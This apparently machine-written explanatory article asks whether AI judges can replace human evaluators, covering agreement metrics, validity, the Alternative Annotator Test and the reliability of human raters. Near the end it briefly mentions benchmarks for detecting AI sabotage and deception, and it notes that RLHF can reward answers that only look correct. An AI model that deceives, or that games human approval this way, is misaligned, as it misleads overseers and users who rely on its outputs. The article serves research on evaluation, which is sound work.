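# Can Automated Evaluation Replace Human Evaluation as AI Systems Improve?

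## What would it mean to replace human evaluation?

Evaluation in artificial intelligence means finding out how good a system's output or behaviour is. Developers use it to choose between versions of a model, buyers use it to choose between products, and regulators use it to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. For a long time, most evaluation of language output was human evaluation, in which people read what a system has written and grade it. These people may be paid raters, experts or the system's own users. Automated evaluation is any grading in which no person judges the item being graded. It has spread quickly since 2023, when developers began to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to grade the output of other models. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, describes a new paradigm that emerged "to replace humans and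 statistical metrics".

### One answer, five graders

Suppose an evaluator has to judge how well a chatbot answers a woman who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot says in a warm, orderly paragraph that she can take it with food for a few days. It doesn't mention that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and, in some patients, harm the kidneys.

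A crowdworker, someone without special expertise who is paid to rate items online, would probably rate it highly. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large sample of online participants rated chatbot answers to patients' questions above physicians' answers for both quality and empathy. They also found more empathy in answers they thought a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them.

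A doctor evaluating a medical answer would check whether it leaves out a necessary warning. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to the same thirty questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated the chatbots differently on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand. The contrast is only suggestive, because there were just fifteen raters and the two groups used different scales.

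Only the patient knows how bad the knee is and, a week later, whether the advice helped. But she may not know that anything is missing. According to *But it sounded confident*, users often recognise inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, but they can miss errors when the condition is ambiguous or seems low-risk, as a sore knee does.

A text-similarity score counts the words that a chatbot's answer shares with a reference answer somebody wrote beforehand. If the reference reads "ibuprofen is not safe with lisinopril" and the chatbot writes "ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril", all five of the chatbot's words occur in the reference (a precision of 1) and five of the reference's six words occur in the chatbot's answer (a recall of 0.83). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.91 out of 1 even though the missing "not" reverses the meaning.

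The last grader is an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade output. It receives the question and the answer, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria) and sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a mark, usually with reasons. The marks depend a good deal on what the judge receives. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared automated marks with those of medical experts by correlation, where 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 to 0.87 for an AI judge with a reference answer, 0.01 to 0.27 for one without, and -0.17 to 0.45 for text-similarity scores.

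Two automated graders can also give conflicting results. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, on 5,000 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. The retrained model beat the original on every similarity score, but GPT-4, acting as judge, slightly favored the original. No doctor took part, so the study can't show which grader was right.

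### The kinds of automated evaluation

Text-similarity scores came first. BLEU, which researchers devised in 2002 for machine translation, measures what share of a text's word sequences also appear in a human reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries, and the 0.91 above is a score from its simplest version. Such scores take little compute and are repeatable, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that they assume the task has a fixed target. Test suites and proof checkers, which AI developers took over from programming and mathematics, ignore wording. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from what precedes it. Somebody still has to write the tests or state the theorem.

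AI judges, widely used since 2023, brought automated grading to open-ended text. They either score one answer at a time or pick the better of two. An ordinary AI judge works only from the material it is given, which is a handicap when the correct grade depends on other information, such as the files a coding system changed or this month's prescribing information. The newest judges gather evidence before grading by running code, opening files or searching for sources. Such a judge could look up the interactions of lisinopril. You and colleagues found that the advantage of these judges over ordinary ones was uneven on existing benchmarks.

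### Reliability, validity and the gold standard

An evaluator is reliable if it gives consistent verdicts, and valid if its verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. An AI judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its verdicts would depend only on the order of the answers.

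Two studies found milder cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 AI judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers, in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability above 0.95), but the order of the answers shifted those verdicts 19 and 12 percentage points away from an even split. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested validity more directly, by editing texts. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning and change it when a small edit alters the meaning. Seven AI judges scored 0.945 on the first requirement and 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect when an edit made a claim broader but miss when it made the claim more confident.

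The gold standard is the set of judgements against which evaluators score all other judgements. In research on search engines, it comes from human assessors who work for NIST, the American standards agency, and decide which passages are relevant to a query. Judgements can serve as the gold standard without being good. Most research on AI judges uses human marks as the gold standard, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that the instructions behind those marks were often vague, so an AI judge that correlates highly with them may be matching something ill defined.

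### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a doctor and an AI judge each review the same 100 chatbot answers, and each calls 94 acceptable and 6 unsafe. They agree on 89 of the acceptable answers but only one of the unsafe ones. Agreement is 90%, even though the judge accepted five of the six answers the doctor called unsafe.

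Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if each evaluator handed out the same verdicts at random. Here p_o is 0.90. By chance both would say "acceptable" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and "unsafe" with probability 0.06 × 0.06, which together make 0.887. Kappa is therefore 0.013 / 0.113, or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The table sets this judge (A) beside two others that grade the same answers.

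| AI judge | Unsafe answers caught, of 6 | Acceptable answers passed, of 94 | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 89 | 90% | 0.11 | 56% |
| B | 5 | 84 | 89% | 0.43 | 86% |
| C (passes everything) | 0 | 94 | 94% | 0 | 50% |

Judge C has the highest agreement but evaluates nothing. Judge B is clearly the best choice, yet its kappa of 0.43 counts only as "moderate" on the customary scale given in Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when one verdict is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles the rare cases well. It proposes balanced accuracy instead, which averages the share of unsafe answers caught and the share of acceptable ones passed. That works if the doctor's verdicts are correct, but kappa is less misleading if the doctor is only another fallible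 evaluator.

This effect occurs in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated legal analysis, two sets of ratings for the form of a summary were identical 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of -0.11, because nearly all the ratings were the same. Chance produces less agreement when verdicts vary more. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between an AI judge and physicians on answers to Mayo Clinic patients, with a kappa of 0.852, which implies that chance would have produced about 53% agreement. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance may not explain all of that gap, since their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie and their kappa apparently includes them.

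Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. If doctors and an AI judge each rank five chatbots, there are ten pairs of chatbots to compare. Tau is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If they disagree on one pair, tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Clarke and Dietz (2024) therefore interpret a tau of 0.84 as disagreement on 8% of pairs in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. An AI judge that scored every chatbot two points too high could still have a tau of 1. Although a high tau is good evidence about which system is better, it is poor evidence about whether a given answer is safe.

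### Three jobs

People do three jobs in evaluation, and debates about replacing them often fail to distinguish these jobs. The first is scoring, which means reading and marking individual items. The second is checking, which means comparing an automated scorer's marks with human ones to decide how far to trust the scorer. The third is setting the criteria and taking responsibility for the result. This includes deciding what a good answer must contain and what score a system needs for release, and answering to the people affected, such as a patient's family, if the decision was wrong.

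*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical chatbots, uses an AI judge to score answers and physicians to check the judge. The judge marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, checked it on 82,500 of these decisions. On a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, the judge scored 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, an AI judge rated how well 6,291 answers from rheumatology chatbots followed medical guidelines and found 45% of them fully adherent, but the researchers reported weak agreement between the judge and physicians and advised caution about these estimates.

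Many developers check an AI judge against human ratings only once. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the common routine, in which developers collect expert ratings on whatever sample is convenient, see whether agreement with the judge passes some threshold, then discard the ratings and rely on the judge alone. The evaluation criteria can also go wrong unnoticed. In an example from Hamel (2025), *Q: What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?*, users keep complaining of "lag", a language model files the complaints under "performance issues", and the developer never creates a category for slow responses.

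Automation can replace human evaluation to different degrees. A company that lets an AI judge mark its chatbot's answers has replaced human scorers. If a second model audits the judge, the company has also replaced the human checkers. If models also write the rubric and approve the release, no people are left in the process, though they may still be legally liable for the outcome.

### The layer view and the fallback view

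According to the layer view, human evaluation does a job of its own that remains however good automated evaluation becomes. The argument runs:

1. A chatbot or a search engine is good in so far as it serves the people who use it. The standard is a human one, and an automated evaluator can only predict it.
2. A prediction needs checking against the thing it predicts. Both systems and people's needs change, so an old check goes stale.
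3. Another model cannot supply the check. Models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and two models that share a mistake will agree about it.
4. Somebody must decide how much a missed warning weighs against a needless one, and must answer to those whom the decision harms. A program has nothing to lose and cannot answer to anyone.
5. None of these points depends on how accurate the automated evaluator is. A better one changes what people spend their time on and does not end the need for them.

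On the fallback view, evaluation needs people only where automated evaluation still fails, and the need shrinks as it improves:

1. The purpose of evaluation is a correct verdict. Who or what delivers it matters only through accuracy, speed and cost.
2. People are one measuring instrument among several. They tire and disagree, and on difficult material they may know less than the system they are grading.
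3. Once an automated evaluator predicts the quality in question better than the people one could actually hire, keeping those people makes the evaluation worse. The number of such tasks grows as models improve.
4. Checking a scorer and drafting criteria are tasks too, and models can learn to do them. Outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered, can correct an evaluator without anybody's opinion.
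5. An organisation can answer for an instrument's verdicts without repeating them by hand, as a hospital answers for its blood analysers.
6. Human evaluation is therefore a stopgap, and nothing fixes a level below which the need for it cannot fall.

*An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) scores a medical chatbot with six automated measures, but also grades every response by hand because none of the six could "yet" fully substitute for manual grading. The "yet" suggests that human evaluation is a fallback until automated measures improve. Yan, writing for practitioners, goes further, arguing that AI judges can already be far faster, cheaper and more reliable than human annotators. Clarke and Dietz argue that AI judges can never replace people, because only people can supply a gold standard of usefulness.

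Others take a middle position or limit their claim to one setting. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that automated judgements can replace fully manual ones for ranking search systems. Clarke and Dietz wrote their paper to dispute that conclusion. Kim wants the AI judge to supplement human ratings, not replace them.

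In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* (2024), Ehud Reiter, a researcher in text generation, argues that the answer depends on the type of evaluation. He asks which method best predicts the quality that real users would find. By that standard, he thinks most ratings by crowdworkers and students can be replaced, because many such studies are badly designed and the raters seldom resemble the users. He makes an exception for ratings of subtle qualities such as safety and trust, provided that experts or representative users give them. He regards annotation, in which experts read closely and mark each error, as partly replaceable, since a model can take it over only after experts have worked out what to look for. He considers impact evaluation, which measures a system's effect on its users, irreplaceable. His group once ran a randomised trial of a system that wrote letters to help smokers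 quit, and found that it did not work. But such a trial needs people more as users than as judges, since the result is what happens to them, not a rating of the letters, so a supporter of the fallback view could easily accept the need for it.

Companies on both sides of this question have a financial interest in the answer. Banks (2025) argues that "human judgment remains the ground truth" in *What is LLM-as-a-judge?*, published on the website of Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters. Sellers of automated graders have the opposite interest, though their public claims can be modest. *Human-in-the-loop evals* (2025), a page from the software vendor Statsig, recommends starting with automation and adding people where it falls short.

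## How closely do automated judges agree with people, and does agreement rise as models improve?

The main evidence that AI judges can take over scoring is how often their verdicts match people's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic case for AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

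GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other by siding with the majority. If 89% of people prefer answer A on every question, two random people give the same verdict about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a judge that always picks A matches a random person 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if two people agree only about 80% of the time, no judge can match individuals more than about 89% of the time.

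Later studies also found that AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on questions with clear criteria. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which had models grade the accuracy of answers, the most human-like judges reached a kappa of 0.78 to 0.82 with people, whose average kappa with one another was 0.80. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people checked whether responses broke a given rule. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, although each person labelled only 30 responses.

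### Agreement varies widely between tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with existing human judgements. They measured agreement on categories with kappa and agreement on scores with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two evaluators rank items. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, with a wide spread between datasets. The last column below gives the agreement between a single person and the combined human panel.

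| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of replies in conversations (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | -0.24 | 0.27 |

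GPT-4o was closer to the panel than a typical person was on recipes, but it did worse than chance on safety. Part of that failure arose because Bavaresco and colleagues substituted random ratings when a model refused to rate sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict. All the models also agreed with people less on machine-generated text, which is most of what AI judges have to grade, than on human writing.

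*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways of getting a language model to score open-ended work. The simplest, putting an expert's rubric into a single prompt, gave the largest and most consistent gains. The others have a model rewrite the rubric, check a list of required items one by one, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. With the simplest method, GPT-4.1's marks differed from the experts' by an average of 13% of the scale on school essays, 12% on biology answers, 10% on whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, and 4% on records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Automatic tuning raised its error on the harmful requests from 10% to 47%.

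Dev and colleagues also had three nonexperts grade the essays and another three grade the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, they estimated that GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the nonexperts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts. This supports the fallback view's claim that a judge need only beat the people one could actually hire, but six people are too few to establish it.

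### The Alternative Annotator Test

You can't tell from a correlation of 0.6 or a kappa of 0.7 whether a judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore introduces a test with a yes-or-no result. The test compares the judge with each person it might replace, and needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For example, three doctors and an AI judge might each grade the same 100 chatbot answers as good, adequate or unsafe.

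1. **Leave out one doctor.** For each answer, count how many of the other two doctors gave the same grade as the judge, and how many gave the same grade as the doctor left out.
2. **Compare the judge with that doctor.** Say the judge matches the others better on 15 answers, the doctor matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both sides. The judge is therefore at least as good as the doctor on 80% of answers (ρ_f = 0.80), and the doctor is at least as good as the judge on 85% (ρ_h = 0.85).
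3. **Allow for the judge's lower cost.** The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human share. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge's 0.80 now has to beat 0.85 − 0.2, or 0.65.
4. **Check that the result isn't luck.** The test statistic is t = (ρ_h − ρ_f − ε) / (s / √n), where n is the number of answers and s is the standard deviation of the difference from answer to answer. Here t is (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.59 / 10), or about -2.5. A judge that fell short by the full allowance would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the judge wins against this doctor.
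5. **Repeat for the other doctors and correct for multiple tests.** The more comparisons one makes, the likelier a lucky win becomes. A standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, tightens the threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the wins are false.
6. **Compute the winning rate, ω.** This is the share of doctors against whom the judge wins. A judge that wins against two of the three has a winning rate of 0.67, and it passes because the rate is at least 0.5.

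The judge in this example did slightly worse than the doctor and would not have won without the allowance. A judge can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it is a little worse than the person. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, but mistakes on expert tasks often do the most harm.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the six couldn't process images. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

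| Task | Human raters | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Relation between two words | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
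| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram images | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

The judges did best at reading the sentiment of restaurant reviews and the framing of articles. Results also varied within a task. On skin lesions, every judge that could process images passed the test for colour but struggled with shape. Two judges passed the test for summaries once the prompt included four worked examples. No judge passed it on MT-Bench with any kind of prompt, even though Zheng and colleagues had found parity there. The test puts the burden of proof on the judge, and this MT-Bench sample had only 120 items and three experts, so failing doesn't prove the judges were worse than the experts.

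### Newer and larger models

Some of the same researchers have since tested models from 2026. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the earlier test to datasets in which different people rate different items. It replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the judge's. The judge passes if this increases disagreement among the ratings by no more than 10%, the default limit. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

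With their best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller open model, also passed on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model, since every judge passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasion, hate speech, expert ratings of image captions, or loneliness. On loneliness, people agreed at 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' failure. Swapping in the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61.

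The pass rates from the 2025 and 2026 tests don't establish a trend, because the tests, datasets and mix of models differ. Both include the SummEval dataset, which allows a rough comparison. In the newer study, replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised the panel's agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, but using ratings from the two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.54 and 0.52, respectively.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares generations of judges more directly, using three software engineering datasets in which people had rated code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes). The best judges in the original studies were GPT-4-turbo, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent gain over them. The older judges had scored below a human baseline, which compares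 each rater with the median of the others, so there was room for improvement.

RAND's figures suggest that gains are large at first and then level off. On the harmful requests, a judge built on the old Llama 2 was off by 35% of the scale, GPT-4o by 11% and GPT-4.1 by 10%. On essays, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Agreement with human raters can level off even while models get better at judging. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are categories, a judge scores highest on their measure by always matching the majority vote. A stronger model that correctly identifies a flaw most raters missed therefore gets a lower score. The result from He and colleagues shows that the newest models are no closer to the raters in that study, but it doesn't show whether they are better at judging code. It is still evidence against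 the forecast that agreement with people will keep rising as models improve.

### One judge and two panels

Whether agreement rises can also depend on which people a study compares the judge with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, where 16 systems each summarized 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had six Qwen2.5 models rate the same summaries. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 64 times as many as the smallest. The table shows how closely each model's ratings correlate with the experts' average ratings and with the crowdworkers' average ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

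| Judge's parameters | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| *One panel member against the rest* | *0.761* | *0.622* |

Agreement with experts rose steeply as models grew larger, apart from a dip at 3 billion parameters, which Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. Agreement with crowdworkers stayed near zero at every size. Whether larger models appear to be better judges therefore depends on whose ratings they are compared with.

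The crowdworkers rated the summaries fairly consistently. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.622 with the average of the other four, and the panel's combined ratings of coherence had a reliability of 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79. The largest judge predicted the crowd's ratings at least as well as the experts did, so a weak judge does not explain the disagreement with the crowd. The two panels seem to have measured different things. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, which explained 11% to 16% of the variation. Their ratings were therefore almost useless for deciding which system writes the best summaries, and a reliability check would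 not have revealed the problem.

The study covers one dataset, one prompt and one model family that is now old. Even the largest judge scored well below the 0.761 that one expert achieved against the others. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, which probably brought their ratings closer together, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap or argue that either panel was right.

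Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite on scored tasks, where their models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. But they compared across datasets, so the experts and non-experts were mostly rating different texts. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because both groups rated the same texts, but it can't show how common such a gap is. Few datasets include separate ratings of the same items by two identifiable groups.

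### Why agreement is not enough

Correlating an AI judge's marks with human marks tests what measurement theory calls convergent validity, which is whether a new measure agrees with an established one. Agreement is useful evidence only if the established measure is valid and both measure the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues show how loosely researchers have applied this test to SummEval. The original human raters judged fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, looking at five summaries at a time. Of three papers that set AI judges the same task, one gave no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one used the original but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder. One study used a scale of 1 to 3, and another used a scale that went up to 100. A high correlation in such a study is hard to interpret because the people and the judge were given different instructions.

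Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three people with three recent AI judges on legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, but even GPT-5.5, which came closest to the human ranking, correlated with it at only 0.33. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models correlated with human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34, and more strongly with each other. Both results fit the layer view's point about shared mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that a majority vote among AI judges helped little because their errors were correlated.

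Average agreement can also be high when agreement is low on the items that matter most. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of comparisons between a strong chatbot and a weak one, but on only about 70% when the two were close in quality. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model usually faces a close comparison. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and AI ratings of how guarded and how deferential models are in conversation. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.60 on single responses and 0.78 on each model's average. For deference, the single-response correlation was only 0.14.

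Overall scores also hide disputed items. He and colleagues found that people's ratings differed by two points or more, on a scale of 0 to 4, for nearly half of the commit messages. AI judges can look better than people on such items, but some of that advantage arises because selecting items on which raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will score badly against each other. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on the code summaries, and selected the disputed items without using that person's ratings, the person showed the same apparent advantage.

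A single score can also hide differences between groups of people. Omar and colleagues examined chatbot safety ratings from 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four automated judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Do human raters face the same test?

Supporters of the fallback view can reply that few people hold human raters to this standard. A company that hires crowdworkers to grade its chatbot seldom checks whether their ratings are valid, and the SummEval crowdworkers would have passed the usual reliability check. Bavaresco and colleagues accept that human annotators may need validating too, since people and models can agree because they share a bias. Some disagreements are also human errors. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning on items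 where they had disagreed with it, people called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. But a persuasive explanation can change the mind of someone who was right, so the 34% may overstate how often GPT-4 was correct.

Imperfect agreement with people does not by itself make an AI judge unfit, because any one person also agrees with others imperfectly. The Alternative Annotator Test accounts for this by scoring the human and the judge against the same other human raters. Both should still be checked against something other than agreement where possible. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, people and models sorted photographs into categories, and the correct labels were known independently. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate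 combinations passed. On that task, agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy. But most of the tasks for which developers want AI judges have no such answer key, and on those tasks the test cannot detect mistakes that the judge and the human raters share.

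## How reliable are human evaluators, and can they judge systems that know more than they do?

An AI judge that agrees with human raters is only as good as those raters, and good ones are expensive and slow. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that a person may have to read a whole book to check a summary of it. She adds that many people use AI because experts cost too much or are unavailable. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI researchers had contractors review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and a typical review took about fifty minutes.

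How much people agree depends on what they have to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1 (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer, which is obvious, but 0.64 on whether the text contained a factual error, which takes effort to check.

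A separate group gave the same texts an overall rating from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered that rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. First impressions also affected how crowdworkers marked specific errors. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer false.

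### The pull of a confident style

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, but missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their marks are not an unbiased standard. The models are now obsolete, but the bias is in the raters, and newer models write at least as fluently.

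AI judges have similar weaknesses to human evaluators. Huyen cites studies from 2023 in which both favoured longer answers, AI judges more strongly than people. She also notes that AI judges tend to prefer the answer they see first, while people tend to prefer the one they see last.

### Crowdworkers, professionals and chatbots

Raters' expertise can change which system wins. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations that crowdworkers had already scored. Narayanan recounts that the two groups ranked the systems substantially differently, as did the two panels of summary raters in Narayanan's study. The professionals also used a more detailed method, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' ratings more closely than the crowdworkers'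 scores did, so automated evaluation was already better than the cheapest human evaluation on one task before AI judges existed.

Some crowdworkers use chatbots to do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers they hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. Workers have less reason to seek help with clicking on a score than with writing a summary. But if they do get their ratings from a chatbot, researchers are paying human rates for an AI judge's ratings. This would also inflate the measured agreement between AI judges and people.

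### When the system knows more than the evaluator

Better pay and screening can reduce careless rating, but they can't give raters knowledge that only the system has. Huyen observes that most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but few can do so in doctoral-level mathematics. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares how more than 420 laypeople and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered the same questions. The table shows the share of correct answers on five of the eight tasks in the paper's main comparison. The majority column combines the answers of up to three people.

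| Task | One person | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (FACTS Search) | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI (SHADE-Arena) | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Detecting deception by an AI (Hidden Agenda) | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
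| *All eight tasks* | *43.5%* | *49.9%* | *68.9%* |

People scored higher only on Hidden Agenda, by one question out of 60. Experts would have done better on the science questions. Answering a question is also harder than checking an answer, so the table probably understates how well people evaluate. But a capable system can make a wrong answer look right, which makes checking harder.

### Training on human approval

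Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If people approve of answers that merely look correct, training rewards the model for producing such answers.

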